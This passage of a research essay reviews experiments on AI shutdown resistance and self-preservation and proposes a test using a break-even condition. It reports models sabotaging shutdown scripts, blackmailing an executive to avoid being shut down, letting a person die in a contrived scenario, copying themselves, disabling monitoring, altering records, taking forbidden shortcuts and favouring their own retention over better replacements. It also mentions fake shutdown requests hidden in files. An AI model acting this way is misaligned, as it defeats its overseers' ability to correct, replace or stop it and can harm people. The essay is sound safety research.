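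Shutdown was practically certain if the model complied, so p in the break-even condition was close to 1. Resisting took a few commands, and Thorstad mentions no penalty for trying, so C was close to zero. A maximizer that cared at all about the remaining problems would resist under these conditions, so the high rates of resistance fit the modest claim that shutdown is a loss. They don't show that the same models would resist a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, or would give up much to avoid it.

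The low rates are more informative about small chances of shutdown. If a maximizer doesn't resist a certain shutdown, it has even less reason to resist an unlikely one, provided the stakes and the risks and drawbacks of resisting stay the same. For GPT-5 and o3, one added instruction nearly always outweighed the rest of the task. A model with much more at stake might behave differently.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The task involved no significant harm, it was only one task in one study, and most of the resistance after the added instruction came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks the results for the other twelve might well be evidence against widespread resistance.

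### Clearer instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had to collect maths problems and submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would prevent it from finishing. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
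|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than it is because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save results or submit early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

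In the last version, the model had finished its work, so shutdown could no longer interfere with its assigned goal. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

The version that threatened the model with replacement kept the clear instruction about precedence, so it tests only whether that instruction still works when the model faces a worse outcome.

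Palisade's own follow-up, published while Google DeepMind was preparing these results, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Palisade's wording also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tested it in its own set-up. The two teams seem to agree on much of the cause. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade's researchers think a drive to complete the task is a more likely explanation than a will to survive, and they titled the journal version *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

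A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the original argument predicts. In the commenter's view, the models recognize that avoiding shutdown would help, but give more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut as models become better at long tasks. According to a reply, there is no evidence here that the models protect themselves in every setting, which is different from protecting a task someone has just given them.

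The commenter is right about the logic, since Omohundro's robot also resists shutdown only so that it can keep playing chess. But the reply's point matters for safety, because if the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can also say that shutdown comes first. This may not work on a goal that the model acquired in training.

### Blackmail with no milder option

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a more alarming test in 2025. According to Chin, they gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

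Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chin reports that instructing models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. In a more extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived", and confirmed in a later post that some models took harmful actions in scenarios involving murder.

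These results show that a model may take actions with drastic effects on other people, but not that it would do so to avoid a small danger. Shutdown was only hours away, and the model only had to send a message to make a threat. If a model gave no weight to the harm, even a threat that was unlikely to work could be better than certain shutdown. Because the scenario removed milder options, the results also don't show how often a model would choose blackmail over asking the executive to reconsider.

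Chin also describes tests that Apollo Research, another research organization, ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When researchers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and it found messages about its coming replacement, it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs. It tried to disable monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs with a strongly worded goal and less than 1 per cent without one. Apollo presented these as tests of the model's capabilities, not its usual behaviour.

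Later training reduced the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up the original study. Chin reports that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic claims that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation. Since the scenario is now public, a perfect score is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in situations they haven't seen. The later Anthropic post describes other failures in simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

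### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary software work. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its trusted operator. It also counted as resisting if it carried on working.

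Resistance was uncommon. It averaged 0.8 per cent on coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on recorded conversations with real developers. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

Some refusals had a reasonable explanation. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models described the request as suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the cases where they resisted, though few had used the signature check. When the models had no way to verify the request, Qwen's resistance rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. But an outsider can easily stop a model that obeys every unverified request. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models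 read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

Doubts about authority don't fully explain the resistance, since about 61 per cent of resistant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. For some models, the stated reason was to finish or submit their work.

In all three settings, the model resisted least when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This request didn't include an order to stop, but it made finishing worthless, so a model that cares about completing the task would lose its reason to resist.

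On SWE-bench Verified, resistance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end. V could be highest near the end if work counts only once the model submits it. A shutdown just before submission would then lose all the work, when the model is more likely to succeed if it continues. The pattern did not hold elsewhere. Qwen's resistance on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mostly because it treated fewer late requests as suspicious.

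Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests only how a model responds to a request, not whether it tries to prevent one. On the stronger version of the argument, an AI would try to prevent the request while shutdown is still only a possibility.

### Breaking rules to finish a job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown controls, and others took another team's money or computing time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

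The researchers also changed the circumstances one at a time. When the official procedure was available, models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. The shortcut was then the only way to finish the task, just as resistance is the only way for an AI to keep running when shutdown is otherwise certain. Models still refrained in about 82 per cent of these runs, usually leaving the task unfinished.

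When the rules allowed the shortcut, models also took it more often if it helped with the task (about 8 per cent of runs) than if it did not (about 0.5 per cent). This is what one would expect if they were using it as a means to an end.

Telling the models that success was critical did not change the overall rate. This is only weak evidence against the break-even condition, in which larger stakes can make resistance worthwhile, because the official procedure was open in those runs and the models nearly always succeeded when it was. A shortcut could hardly improve their chance of success, so larger stakes added little reason to take one. A fairer test would raise the stakes while blocking the official procedure, but none of the eight variants does both.

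One variant tells the model that someone is watching, which comes close to changing the risk of detection. But detection isn't the same as shutdown, so this doesn't set a value for q. The rate was also already only 4 in 210, so telling the model it was being watched could not have lowered it much.

A follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that giving them an acceptable alternative can reduce shortcuts. In three of the tasks with the official procedure blocked, they took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. The number fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the rules had the same effect.

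### Choosing between itself and a better system

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring how much performance a model would give up to avoid being replaced. The researchers showed 23 models test scores for an AI system already in use and a possible replacement that was up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model judged the same comparison twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The researchers recorded a bias when a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second.

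Thirteen of the 23 models showed this bias in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was highest when the replacement's advantage was below 2 points, and generally fell as the advantage grew. If the models were protecting themselves, many would therefore still accept a replacement that had a large enough performance advantage.

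But the company bears that loss, and it counts as C only if the model cares about the company's performance. When the advantage is small, a model could also honestly judge that switching isn't worth the trouble. Migliarini and colleagues checked for this by asking the models to judge as outsiders. In that role, the models often favoured the old system when the advantage was small, but changed their recommendation as it grew. The most biased models resisted replacement when they played the existing system, even when they favoured replacement as outsiders.

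The models may also have been playing a role. A model given the role of an existing product may argue for that product as a salesperson would, without any tendency to protect itself in other settings. A low rate is also not always a sign of good judgement. In a version of the test with real systems and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacements that scored worse than it did.

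### Telling the explanations apart

These experiments leave several explanations open. A model may tend to keep itself running whatever its task, or it may resist shutdown only to finish the task. It may also be unsure which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the researchers change the test, assuming the motive is strong enough to affect behaviour.

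| Change to the test | If the model protects itself | If it wants to finish the task | If the instructions confuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Still resists | Complies | Complies |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Still resists | Complies | Depends on the wording |
| Finishing the task leads to its own shutdown | Avoids finishing | Finishes | Depends on the wording |
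| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | May still resist | May still resist | Complies |

Google DeepMind's results from after the task was finished are evidence against a strong general tendency towards self-preservation in the three models it tested. Confusion could explain the effect of clearer wording, but so could a tendency to prioritise finishing the task while giving more weight to explicit orders. Sabotage after an unambiguous instruction, or refusal after a successful signature check, is harder to explain as confusion.

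*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested what models do when finishing a task endangers them. In a simulated world, agents had to cross a lethal zone to reach treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the task every time, while the danger made some other models less reliable. In that simulation, the assigned task outweighed any tendency those three models had to protect themselves.

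Other evidence points towards self-preservation. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gave a financial agent access to a company's records, threatened it, and linked risky behaviour to a self-preservation trait in the model. This correlation does not establish that the trait caused the behaviour. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post points to the blackmail study, where models seemed to resist even without a specific goal. Trying to finish a task can't easily explain such cases, though imitation might. According to heise, Anthropic said the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving.

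Awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction. In Google DeepMind's version with a prior warning, Gemini suggested in its written reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge in 89 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply. A model that treats a shutdown notice as part of a puzzle may resist more than it would in real use. But Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. Migliarini and colleagues found that telling the model plainly that it was being evaluated reduced the bias of one version of Qwen from 33 to 20 per cent and left another version almost unchanged.

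Realistic settings may reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues asked other AI models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each recording was to come from a test. The developer conversations averaged 0.79 after the shutdown request, close to the 0.81 for genuine conversations in a separate collection. Recordings from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98.

### A test with small chances

A search found no experiments that separately varied the chance of shutdown, the downside of resisting, and the risk of provoking shutdown. Existing tests mostly involve certain or imminent shutdowns.

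| Test | Shutdown if the model complied | Price of resisting | Risk of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Practically certain | A few commands | No stated penalty |
| Lynch and colleagues | Planned for the same day | A message | Left to the model to judge |
| Biyani and colleagues | Immediate | None | No stated penalty |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A threat in only some tasks | Usually breaking a rule | Watched or not, with no stated chance of shutdown |
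| Migliarini and colleagues | Certain if people followed its advice | Up to 5 points of the company's performance | No stated penalty |

An experiment could fill the gap with a simulated job that has no effect outside the test. The model's goal would be to complete as many items as possible. The researchers would offer it a protective measure that takes as much time as completing a stated number of items. They would also tell it the chance of early shutdown with and without the measure, including any shutdown that the measure provokes.

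They could then change one number at a time and find the chance of shutdown at which the model starts to protect itself. The break-even condition, p = q + C/V, predicts this point for a maximizer. The last column gives the prediction for an agent that puts avoiding shutdown above everything else.

| Items at stake (V) | Items given up (C) | Chance of shutdown if it resists (q) | A maximizer resists when p is above | A safety-first agent resists when p is above |
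|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5% | 5.2% | 5% |

Only results like those in the last column would support the claim that any chance of shutdown justifies any precaution. A model that responded only to the wording of its instructions would show no consistent change as the numbers changed. Real models would probably not switch to resisting at an exact point, so the researchers would have to look for a rise in resistance around that point. If they saw no resistance in 300 runs at a given setting, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent.

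Before the main test, the researchers should check that the model can do arithmetic with small probabilities when its own shutdown isn't involved. Otherwise, they could mistake an error, such as treating one in a million as one in a hundred, for an unusually strong preference for survival.

Running the test once with the protective measure allowed and once with it forbidden would show how much weight the model gives the rule. Suppose that with 100 items at stake and no risk in resisting, the model starts to protect itself at a 2 per cent chance of shutdown when the measure is allowed, but only at 40 per cent when it is forbidden. It would then be treating breaking the rule as equivalent to losing 38 items. If it never took the forbidden measure, even when shutdown was certain, it would be treating breaking the rule as equivalent to losing at least 98. Repeating the test with 1,000 items would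 show whether the model still followed the rule when more was at stake.
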